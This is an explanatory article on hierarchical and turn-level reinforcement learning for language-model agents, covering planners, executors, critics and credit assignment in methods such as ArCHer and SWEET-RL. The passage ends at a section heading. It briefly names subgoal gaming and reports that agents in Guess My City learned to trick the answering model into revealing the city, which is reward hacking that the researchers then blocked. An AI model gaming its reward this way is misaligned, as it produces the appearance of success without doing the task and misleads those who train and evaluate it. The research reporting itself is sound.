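# Hierarchical reinforcement learning for language-model agents: planners, executors and credit assignment

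## Two levels of decision in a language-model agent

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits that behaviour into levels that work at different speeds. A slow level chooses an intermediate aim, or judges a whole stretch of behaviour at once, while a fast level makes the individual moves. The founding papers of the 1990s tested the idea on mazes and grid worlds. More recently, several groups have applied it to language-model agents, which are large language models that pursue a task over many rounds, writing a command and reading the result each time.

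The reason for using two levels is the long delay between a decision and its reward. An agent often learns only at the end of a run whether it succeeded. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that by then the agent may have written tens of thousands of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time). Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those tokens caused the success. A hierarchy might make this easier, because a run with ten thousand tokens may contain only three or four subgoals.

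### One task at three time scales

In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) turned simulated household chores into text games. In one type of task, the agent is told to "clean some cup and put it in cabinet". It starts in the middle of a room and reads a list of the furniture. The list doesn't include the cup's location, so the agent may have to search several cupboards. It then has to carry the cup to a sink, wash it, find the cabinet and put the cup there. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives its agent ten command forms for such games, including "go to", "take", "open", "clean" and "put". The game responds to each command with a line or two of text, or just "Nothing happens" if the command fails.

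A short and rather lucky run, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

| Subgoal in force | Turns | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| find a cup | 1–2 | go to countertop 1; take cup 1 from countertop 1 |
| clean the cup | 3–4 | go to sinkbasin 1; clean cup 1 with sinkbasin 1 |
| put the cup in the cabinet | 5–7 | go to cabinet 1; open cabinet 1; put cup 1 on cabinet 1 |

Each command belongs to one turn, which is everything the model writes between two responses from the environment and usually includes some reasoning. This run has seven turns and three subgoals, the same subgoals that Peng and colleagues identified for this task. At 100 tokens per turn, the run has 700 tokens. A segment is a series of consecutive turns during which the subgoal stays the same. The planner is the level that chooses subgoals, and the executor is the level that chooses commands under the current subgoal.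 The same model may do both.

The lowest level of this hierarchy is a matter of convention. ALFWorld's text games run parallel to a robot simulator. A language-model agent playing the text games treats "go to sinkbasin 1" as a primitive action, but for the robot the same command is a subgoal, which a separate controller has to turn into a sequence of small moves and rotations.

### Returns, values and advantages

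The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, both of which depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The agent's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights.

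Researchers apply this scheme to language models at two scales. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the token scale, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old text with that token added. At the turn scale, the state is the history of the interaction and the action is a whole turn. The transition is uncertain because it depends on the environment's reply. The agent cannot see inside closed cupboards, so it must use the history in place of the true state of the kitchen.

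The return is the total reward from step $t$ onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1-t} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the cup task gives an outcome reward of 1 on the last turn and nothing before. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per turn, the return from the first turn is $0.95^6$, about 0.74. With the same discount per token, the return from the first of 700 tokens is effectively zero. Yang and colleagues report that language-model training commonly sets $\gamma$ to 1, which is possible because episodes are finite. This stops the return from shrinking, but it doesn't help the learner identify which tokens were useful.

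Three further quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) \;\big|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\big]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The value $V$ is the average return from a state under the current policy. The action-value $Q$ is the average return if the agent first takes a particular action, which is the reward for that action plus the discounted value of the next state. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state. For example, if an agent holding a dirty cup succeeds 60% of the time, but 50% of the time after going to the fridge, then going to the fridge has an advantage of −0.1 (with no discount), even though the agent may still succeed.

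Training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected return $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The update makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The true advantage is unknown, and the simplest substitute is the return of the sampled run. This is correct on average but very noisy, since a successful run reinforces both the detour to the fridge and the washing of the cup.

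The two scales meet in one identity. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{i} \mid s_t,\, a_t^{1},\dots,a_t^{i-1})$$

where $a_t^i$ is the $i$-th of the turn's $L$ tokens. A single judgement about a turn can therefore train all its tokens, without anybody having to estimate what each token was worth.

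### Two ways to estimate an advantage

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second predictor beside the policy. This critic estimates $V(s)$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), an earlier method from the same group, turns the critic's estimates into advantages. It starts from the surprise at each step, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds up the surprises that follow with shrinking weights:

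$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{\ell=t}^{T-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell-t}\, \delta_\ell$$

If washing the cup raises the critic's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, that turn gets a surprise of +0.3 (again without discount), even though the game has given no reward yet. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the advantages rely on the critic. The sum includes only the immediate surprise when $\lambda = 0$ and equals the actual return minus $V(s_t)$ when $\lambda = 1$. PPO then uses these advantages to update the policy, but clips the update so that once an action's probability has moved slightly from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain. The method's weak point is the critic, which must learn from the same sparse rewards as the policy.

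Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO (Shao et al., 2024), does not use a critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the cup task succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, including the tokens that sent the agent to the fridge. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. One could compare attempts from each decision point instead of from the start, but Peng and colleagues judge that this would take too much computation in long interactive tasks, because every decision would need its own batch of continuations.

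Both are flat methods when they treat the agent as one policy at one time scale.

### Options: actions that last

Most of the vocabulary for describing decisions at more than one time scale comes from the options framework. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a course of action with three parts: a set of states in which it may start, an internal policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a termination condition $\beta(s)$ that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. Their example of a longer option is opening a door. The option is available where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door is open. "Clean the cup" is also an option. It can start once the agent holds a cup, its policy takes the agent to the sink, and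 it ends when the cup is clean.

Above the options sits a policy that chooses among them. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the set of options is fixed and each one runs to its end, the choices among them form a semi-Markov decision process, which differs from the ordinary kind in that a decision may last for any number of steps. This lets standard learning rules work at the upper level with little change. After an option $o$ has run for $k$ steps, from state $s$ to state $s'$, the learner updates

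$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected along the way and $\alpha$ is a step size. In the invented run the three options last two, two and three turns. News of the final reward reaches the opening decision in three hops instead of seven, and in a search through fifteen drawers the saving would be larger.

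Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the saving on a grid of four rooms. They supplied options that walk from anywhere in a room to one of its two doorways, and put the goal in a doorway. After two sweeps of planning with single steps, only cells within two steps of the goal had useful values, whereas with the doorway options every cell did. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed single steps as well, because the doorway options lead only to doorways. The theory likewise guarantees only that the learner converges on the best behaviour the given options allow, which may fall short of the best possible.

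They also considered dropping an option midway. The agent should switch if choosing afresh has a higher value than carrying on. They proved that a policy that does this is no worse than one that always waits for the option to end. An agent that has opened six empty drawers under the subgoal "find a cup in the drawers" is in roughly that position.

### Feudal learning: pay for obedience

The options framework doesn't specify how to obtain the internal policies, and the doorway experiments used hand-written ones. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) had already addressed this problem by proposing a chain of managers, each of which sets the tasks and rewards for the level below. The design follows two rules.

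Under reward hiding, a worker earns its reward for doing what its manager asked, whether or not this serves the manager's own goal. A worker that ignores the order gets nothing, even if it happens to bring about what the manager wanted. In the kitchen example, an executor told to "clean the cup" would earn its reward for cleaning it even if the task called for a clean plate. This lets an agent learn from failed attempts, so it can learn to wash cups even if it never finds the cabinet. Dayan and Hinton note that low-level managers can become competent at their tasks before the system has ever reached its top-level goal.

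Under information hiding, each level receives only the information it needs for its own decisions. The manager gives the worker a subgoal, such as cleaning a cup, without the reason for it, and the worker doesn't report how it got to the sink.

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a 32-by-32 maze, which they divided into quarters, and those into quarters again, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. Managers updated their estimates only when the levels below had obeyed, so they didn't learn from orders that were never carried out. The feudal system was slower than ordinary flat learning at first, because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but it later reached the goal much faster. The same thing happened after they moved the goal. Dayan and Hinton warned that they had made little effort to tune either system,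 so the size of the gap means little.

The paper lists three weaknesses of the scheme that still apply. The task must be divided sensibly from the start. Workers must master every order they might receive, including pointless ones. A manager with a coarse view can lack information that determines what happens next, which in bad cases makes the problem insoluble at its level.

It is easy to check whether an agent in a maze has reached the next region, but when a subgoal is written in natural language, something has to judge whether it has been completed. That judgment may come from a check in the environment, another model, or the executor's own statement. ALFWorld is an easy case because the game stores its state as a list of logical facts, so a program can look up whether the cup is clean, though it could not look up whether the agent had completed a subgoal like "search the kitchen sensibly".

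### What changes with language models

Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey three decades of this work in *Discovering Temporal Structure* and are cautious about its benefits. Hierarchy can help an agent explore, assign credit and reuse skills in new tasks. But any optimal policy can be written in primitive actions alone, so the case for hierarchy rests on efficiency. A poorly matched decomposition can slow learning or leave the agent stuck with mediocre behaviour, and finding a good one from scratch may take more data and computation than solving the task without hierarchy. Prior knowledge can make that search easier. Language models look promising as a source of it because a pretrained model can propose subgoals such as "find a cup" before it has any experience with the task, though those subgoals may not help training.

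Klissarov and colleagues also argue that hierarchy lies in the learning algorithm, not the architecture, so even a single network can count as hierarchical if the algorithm trains it to produce behaviour that extends over time. This matters because the schemes for language models look very different on the surface.

Systems differ partly in where their designers draw the boundary between levels. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) draws it between turns and tokens. For a shopping agent, the text "search[queen-sized bed, black]" is one action at the upper level, while "search", "[" and "queen" are separate actions at the lower. The upper level is a critic that estimates the value of whole turns, and the method uses no written subgoals. Peng and colleagues draw the boundary higher, between a subgoal and the turns that serve it. The two choices are compatible in principle, since the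 cup task has subgoals, turns and tokens.

Designers also have to decide whether the levels share parameters. In HiPER, one model fills in marked fields at every turn: whether to keep or switch the subgoal, what the subgoal is, and which command to issue. Using two separate models instead would allow one to be trained while the other stays fixed. Shared weights prevent this because any update to the planning also changes the execution.

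The designs differ most in how they assign rewards. HiPER uses only the reward from the environment, with no bonus for completing a subgoal. ArCHer rewards the tokens of a turn according to the upper-level critic's estimate of that turn. A feudal design would reward the executor for each completed subgoal, which gives it far more frequent feedback but makes it dependent on the quality of both the subgoals and the judge that decides whether they are complete.

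All of these choices face problems that predate language models. Credit has to be divided between levels, and each level learns while the other's behaviour keeps changing (non-stationarity). Subgoals can become useless, and an agent can earn subtask rewards without advancing the task (subgoal gaming).

### The test environments

Experiments on these schemes use a small set of text environments. ALFWorld has six types of household task. Some only require moving an object, while others require heating, cooling or cleaning it first, or finding two of them. WebShop simulates a shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a written request. ScienceWorld sets elementary-school science tasks, such as boiling a substance or testing whether an object conducts electricity, in a simulated building full of equipment. In Twenty Questions, the agent tries to identify a hidden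 object by asking yes-or-no questions, so almost all the skill is in choosing the next question.

ALFWorld suits hierarchical methods unusually well. The scripted expert that Shridhar and colleagues wrote to provide demonstrations breaks each task into a fixed sequence of subgoals (find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, and so on), so success on ALFWorld is weak evidence that a method will work on tasks that don't divide so neatly. The benchmark has 3,553 training tasks, but only 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones. In new rooms, a single task changes the overall score by about 0.7 percentage points. It changes the score for tasks that require finding and placing two objects by almost 6 points, because there are only 17 of them. The models are also small by current standards. Peng and colleagues trained versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues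 used none larger than 7 billion.

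## Valuing whole turns while training single tokens

Zhou and colleagues designed ArCHer, with its turn-level critic above a token-level policy, to avoid the drawbacks of earlier methods. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from runs by the current policy and discards them after each update, which is wasteful when every run needs a web server or a human partner. Off-policy methods can reuse old runs, but if they treat each token as an action, they have to carry the final reward back through a very long chain of steps. On one task, a token-level method of this kind took more than ten days to converge, while simple imitation of the best runs took less than a day.

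Treating the whole turn as one action shortens the chain of actions, but standard off-policy learning then has to find the best possible turn in each state, and there are too many possible texts to search. ArCHer avoids this search because its critic rates only turns that the policy generates. A policy-gradient update then makes the better-rated turns more likely.

### One round of training

Training starts from a model already trained to imitate mediocre examples of the task. In each round, the agent plays a batch of games, 128 in most of the experiments. It stores each turn $a$ in a replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$, along with the state $s$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.

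The critic consists of two models, one for the action-value $Q$ of a turn and one for the value $V$ of a state. They learn by minimising two squared errors:

$$J_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - r - \gamma V_{\bar\psi}(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

$$J_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\big(V_\psi(s) - Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

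The first loss moves the value of a turn towards the reward it earned plus the discounted value of the next state. The second moves the value of a state towards the average $Q$ of the turns that the current policy $\pi_\phi$ would generate in that state.

The bars mark target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the two models. After each step, each copy moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards its original, $\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\bar\theta + \tau\theta$. Each model learns from the other's estimates, so without the delay every update would immediately shift the target for the next one.

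The two losses together make old records usable. The environment's reply to a turn doesn't depend on which version of the policy wrote it, so the record stays valid. The rest of the episode does depend on the policy, so the loss for $V$ uses freshly written turns to keep its estimates current. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained the critic directly on the returns of past runs. The agent learned faster at first but then failed to improve reliably, even though they had limited the buffer to runs from the three latest policies. Shrinking the buffer to the last 48 runs also made learning unstable.

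The policy update comes last. It uses REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and maximises

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\; a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[A(s,a)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \pi_\phi(a^{i}\mid s, a^{1},\dots,a^{i-1})\Big], \qquad A(s,a) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\psi(s)$$

The policy generates a new turn from a stored state, and the critic's advantage for that turn serves as the final reward of a one-turn task. The new turn never goes to the environment, so this step requires computation but no interaction. A typical round has 50 critic updates and three policy updates, and in the first 10 or 20 rounds only the critic is updated.

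### Every token of a good question gets the same credit

In Twenty Questions, the agent gets a reward of −1 for each question until it guesses the hidden object. Suppose $V = -10$ at some point in a game, which means the critic predicts about ten more questions, ignoring the discount. The agent asks "Is it a living thing?", and the answer leads to a state with a value of −7. The target for this turn is $-1 + (-7) = -8$. If $Q$ settles at −8, the advantage is $-8 - (-10) = +2$, and the update assigns that advantage to every token of the question.

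Most of those tokens did not contribute to the advantage. Suppose the policy is equally likely to ask one other question here, "Is it a citrus fruit?", which has an advantage of −2, and no others. The words "Is it a" then get +2 in half of the samples and −2 in the other half. These cancel out over many samples, but any single batch pushes the words up or down at random. The noise gets worse as turns get longer.

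ArCHer has an optional remedy, a token-level baseline $\tilde V_\eta$. This third predictor learns to guess the turn's advantage from the part of the turn written so far. The update then weights token $i$ by $A(s,a) - \tilde V_\eta(s, a^{1},\dots,a^{i-1})$ instead of by $A(s,a)$. In the example the baseline predicts 0 until the word "living" appears and +2 afterwards:

| Credit for each token | Is | it | a | living | thing |
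|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advantage alone | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| With token-level baseline | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The baseline removes credit from "thing", which was nearly certain once "living" was there. It can't remove credit from the words before "living", because it subtracts only what was predictable before each token, and at that point the question could still have turned out good or bad. Even so, the version with the baseline did much better than the version without it in Guess My City, a game in which the agent can ask free-form questions about a hidden city and its turns are longer and more varied. The baseline requires training another GPT-2-sized model, which may not be worthwhile when turns are short.

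### An error bound for the two kinds of critic

Zhou and colleagues also compare turn-level and token-level critics in theory. Let $L$ be the maximum number of tokens in a turn and $N$ the number of recorded turns, and let the token-level discount be $\gamma^{1/L}$, so that a full turn is discounted by $\gamma$ in both cases. Their theorem bounds the expected squared error of the estimated advantages:

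$$\text{token-level error} \le B, \qquad \text{turn-level error} \le \frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt{L}}, \qquad B = \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon + \sqrt{\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{1/L})\sqrt{L}}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a statistical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, which is 7.6 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$. The square root comes from two opposing effects. A token-level critic passes its estimates through $L$ times as many steps, so more error accumulates. But it also gets $L$ training examples from each recorded turn instead of one, which reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt{L}$.

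The factor of 7.6 compares worst-case upper bounds on the two critics' errors, so it doesn't mean that turn-level critics are 7.6 times more accurate. With bounds of 7.6 and 1, the actual errors could be 0.5 for the token-level critic and 0.9 for the turn-level one. The bounds are also on the squared error in the advantages, which doesn't translate into a success rate or a reduction in the data needed. The paper also leaves the ratio itself unsettled, because the formal version of the theorem in the appendix has an extra factor of $L^{1/4}$ in one token-level term, which would raise the ratio to as much as 21 for the same numbers.

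The proof also assumes that the critic can represent the result of any update exactly and that the data cover the situations the policy gets into. It applies to a procedure that fits a series of critics on independent datasets and averages them, whereas ArCHer trains neural networks on one shared buffer. The most useful result is probably a lemma showing that the representation requirement is weaker for turns than for tokens, since any class of critics that meets it at the token level also meets it at the turn level.

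### The experiments of 2024

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters, as the policy and a small RoBERTa model as the critic. The tasks included Twenty Questions, an easier version of it with 10 possible objects instead of 157, Guess My City, WebShop and a text adventure about a murder.

ArCHer was compared with token-level PPO, filtered imitation (which copies the best 10% of recent runs) and CHAI, an older method. Like ArCHer, CHAI has a turn-level critic, but it uses the critic only to pick the best of five candidate turns from a frozen policy. Across three training runs per method, ArCHer had the best median result on every task except the murder mystery, where it tied. CHAI often improved faster at first and then stalled, as one would expect if its policy rarely proposes anything better. On 100 test shopping requests from WebShop, GPT-2 trained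 with ArCHer also beat the much larger GPT-3.5 with hand-written prompts.

The best-known claim about ArCHer is that it needs about 100 times less data than PPO. This claim is based on the Twenty Questions task, where PPO took more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17 and ArCHer took fewer than 1,000. The lowest possible return is −20, and plain imitation of a fixed dataset reached −16.8 in a separate experiment, so the comparison measures how quickly each method reaches a rather poor level. PPO also needed at least 1,024 fresh runs for each stable update on this task, which makes the task an unusually bad case for on-policy learning.

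The reported settings for Twenty Questions are 128 runs per round and 20 rounds before the first policy update. That makes 2,560 runs, which is hard to reconcile with a result from fewer than 1,000 samples unless the two counts use different units. The finding that reusing data helped a lot seems safe, but the factor of 100 shouldn't be applied to other tasks or models.

There is little evidence on larger models. Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Mistral 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and found that the larger model learned much faster. They tested it only on the 10-object version of Twenty Questions and compared it only with ArCHer on GPT-2, so the test doesn't show how ArCHer compares with PPO at that size.

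### Learning from a fixed dataset

ArCHer can also learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs. The policy may then start writing turns unlike any in the data. The critic's ratings for such turns are unreliable, and without new interaction, nothing corrects them. The offline version therefore changes the losses for both the policy and the critic.

For the critic it uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and colleagues introduced in 2021. The aim is to learn the value of choosing well among the recorded turns without searching over unrecorded ones. IQL does this with a lopsided squared error. With $u = Q - V$, the loss is

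$$L_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2$$

where $\tau$ (unrelated to the target-network $\tau$ above) lies between 0.5 and 1. If $\tau = 0.9$, an error where $V$ is too low costs nine times as much as an equal error where it is too high. For two equally common turns with $Q$ values of −8 and −12, the ordinary squared error gives $V = -10$, whereas IQL gives $V = -8.4$, close to the better turn.

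It trains the policy with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues proposed in 2019. The policy imitates the turns in the dataset, weighting each one by $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the turn's advantage. When $\beta = 1$, a turn with an advantage of +2 gets a weight of 7.4 and a turn with an advantage of −2 gets 0.14. This favours the better turns while still training the policy only on turns in the dataset.

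Zhou and colleagues compared several combinations on Twenty Questions:

| Offline method | Average return |
|---|---|
| ArCHer with IQL and AWR | −14.1 |
| ArCHer with a plain critic and AWR | −14.5 |
| ArCHer with IQL, REINFORCE and imitation | −15.3 |
| Filtered imitation | −15.4 |
| Plain imitation | −16.8 |
| ArCHer with IQL and REINFORCE | −20 |

The plain critic estimates the value of the policy that produced the data, with no preference for better turns. Zhou and colleagues take its result as a sign that this preference matters, but the difference is only 0.4 and the table gives no measure of spread. The choice of policy update clearly matters more. With the same IQL critic, switching from AWR to REINFORCE lowered the agent's score from the best to −20, the score of an agent that never guesses the object.

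### When the critic overrates a turn

That collapse is an extreme form of a risk that online ArCHer also faces. ArCHer sets no subgoals, so the agent can't collect rewards for pointless ones, but the policy trains on the critic's estimates, which contain errors. Suppose the critic gives a useless question a $Q$ of −7 when the true value is −11, in a state where $V = -10$. The question gets an advantage of +3 when it should get −1, so the policy asks it more often. $V$ averages $Q$ over the policy's own turns, so the error also raises $V$, which raises the estimates for earlier turns that lead to this state.

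To limit this, ArCHer trains two copies of $Q$ and $V$ and uses the lower of the two estimates. If one copy rates the useless question at −7 and the other at −11, the policy update uses −11. A turn is now overrated only if both copies overrate it. This helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and they probably have some errors in common because they share one language-model encoder and separate only in their final layers. ArCHer also takes the minimum for $V$, which has the opposite effect because a lower $V$ makes the advantage larger. The published ablations don't include a version with a single critic, so it is unclear how much the second one contributes.

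Online training has a stronger safeguard, which offline training lacks. When the policy starts asking the useless question in real games, the buffer records what happens next, and training on those outcomes lowers $Q$ again.

Neither safeguard helps when the flaw is in the environment. In Guess My City, a small language model answers the agent's questions, and the agents learned to trick it into saying the name of the city. The critic correctly valued those turns highly, because they did earn a high reward. Zhou and colleagues blocked the trick by replacing any answer that contained the city's name with a refusal. Some games still ended with the agent repeating one garbled question and the answering model replying with nonsense.

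### Giving the critic the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) appeared a year after ArCHer, with the same first author, Yifei Zhou. It drops most of ArCHer's machinery but still judges whole turns, and it gives the critic information that the policy doesn't have. Its main task is collaborative programming. The agent gets a vague description of a Python function and may exchange up to ten messages with a simulated colleague, a language model that can see the correct code. The agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

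During training the critic also receives the correct code, $c$, which makes valuing turns far easier. If the agent asks how the function should treat an empty list, the critic can check the code to see whether empty lists are a special case. Without the code, it would have to learn the value of such questions from final test results alone. The policy never receives the code, so it still has to learn to ask about such details.

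SWEET-RL has no $Q$ or $V$ and learns the advantage directly. The critic is a language model $\pi_\theta$, and the score of a turn is how much more likely this model finds it than a frozen starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, averaged over the turn's $L$ tokens:

$$A_\theta(s_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^{i}\mid s_t,a_t^{1},\dots,a_t^{i-1},c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^{i}\mid s_t,a_t^{1},\dots,a_t^{i-1},c)}$$

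Training uses pairs of runs at the same task, one better ($+$) and one worse ($-$), and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^{+},a_t^{+},c) - \beta\sum_t A_\theta(s_t^{-},a_t^{-},c)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This raises the scores of all turns in the better run and lowers those in the worse one. A single pair therefore doesn't tell the critic which turn made the difference. It has to pick this up across thousands of pairs, as kinds of turn that are equally common in good and bad runs cancel out. Afterwards the policy writes 16 candidates for each turn, the critic ranks them, and the policy learns from pairs drawn from the top and bottom halves by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward. All of this happens offline.

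With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, SWEET-RL solved 40.4% of the programming tasks, the same as GPT-4o without training. The untrained Llama model solved 22.4%, and a version of DPO that compares whole runs and has no critic solved 34.4%. Zhou and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. When the critic had no access to the correct code, the success rate fell to 31.2%, which is worse than having no critic. Replacing the log-probability score with the usual numerical output layer gave 36.2%. Without the division by $L$, the policy wrote shorter and shorter replies, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

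These results raise doubts about ArCHer's design. In a related test, a critic that predicted success as a single number, much as ArCHer's does, was clearly worse at picking good turns for new tasks, even though it could see the correct code. Zhou and colleagues suspect that predicting a number is too different from what language models learn in pretraining. However, they didn't run ArCHer on these tasks, and their data were fixed in advance, so the critic wasn't corrected by online training. SWEET-RL also needs a reference solution for every training task, which coding exercises have but many open-ended tasks lack.

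### Dropping the replay buffer

*Turn-PPO* keeps the numerical critic and instead drops the off-policy half of ArCHer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a single $V$ for whole turns on fresh runs and compute advantages with GAE from one turn to the next. The method has no replay buffer, $Q$ or target networks. They argue that a token-level critic gives blurred estimates because it has to cover two very different kinds of step. Usually the next state is the old text plus one token, but at the end of a turn a whole web page may arrive at once.

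Valuing whole turns also makes it practical to set the discount below 1 again. The best settings in the tests were $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ per turn, whereas token-level PPO diverged unless both were exactly 1.

PPO's clipping also works differently when applied to whole turns. Turn-PPO compares the probability of the turn before and after an update, and that probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.5% more likely, no token comes near the usual limit of 20%, but the turn becomes about 65% more likely and the clip stops the update. Turn-PPO therefore clips far more often, and Li and colleagues credit this with making training smoother.

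They tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. On WebShop, turn-level PPO beat token-level PPO by only 0.01 to 0.03 in average reward (such as 0.75 against 0.73). The gap was larger on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push may be impossible to undo. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.74 there with turn-level PPO and 2.90 with token-level PPO. GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed during training in three of the five settings, so having a critic seems to have mattered more for stability than whether it judged turns or tokens. But the critic needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's, and small changes to either rate could ruin a run.

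### Adding token-level credit back

Turn-PPO again gives every token in a turn the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, return to the problem that ArCHer's baseline only partly solved. Their critic has one shared body and two outputs, one for turns and one for tokens. GAE runs separately over each, and the credit for token $j$ of turn $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\Big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\Big)$$

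where the bar is the average over the turn's tokens. Subtracting this average means that the token part can shift credit around within the turn but can't change the total.

Chen and colleagues set the token-level $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, so each token's advantage is the actual return minus the critic's estimate just before that token. The return is the same for every token in the turn, so subtracting the average removes it. The remainder depends only on how the critic's estimate changed while the model was writing. In the "living thing" example, with $\alpha = 1$, the first four words get +2.4 and the last gets +0.4. The pattern resembles that of ArCHer's baseline, but the average stays at +2.

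An experiment on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model separates the parts:

| Credit given to the policy | Critic trained on | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn plus centred token credit | turns and tokens | 72.8 |
| Turn plus uncentred token credit | turns and tokens | 55.0 |
| Token credit only | turns and tokens | 67.4 |
| Turn credit only | turns and tokens | 59.8 |
| Turn credit only | turns | 68.0 |
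| Token credit only | tokens | 44.8 |

Adding the two kinds of credit without centring was worse than using turn credit alone, so the centring is essential. The full method's 4.8-point lead over a pure turn-level critic (68.0%) is probably a fairer measure of what token-level credit adds than its 13-point lead over the weaker turn-only version. Chen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ by benchmark, from 0.25 on ScienceWorld to 3 on WebShop.

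The benefit looks smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues report 95.5% on ALFWorld, against 94.3% for Turn-PPO. On ScienceWorld the figures are 52.2% and 50.7%, while token-level PPO reached only 40.6%, so most of the gain there came from judging whole turns. The error bars in these comparisons reflect only repeated sampling from one trained model, and a gap of one or two points could easily disappear if the training were repeated.

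The paper's most practical finding may be that the critic can be much smaller than the language model. Using a critic normally means training a second large model, which GRPO doesn't need. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the language model's 28 layers for the critic. This cut the critic's computing time by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success rates were higher than with the full-depth critic.

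Later methods have adopted ArCHer's turn-level value more than its other parts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists several that build on it. AgentPRM, like ArCHer, trains its critic at each step on the critic's own later estimates. ITPO derives turn-level credit without training an explicit critic, and the survey describes it as competitive with a fraction of the compute. Fewer methods have adopted the replay buffer. Yang and colleagues list off-policy training with a critic among the approaches that remain largely unexplored for language models, although the main reason for building ArCHer was to reduce the interaction needed for training.

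## Assigning credit to subgoals within one model

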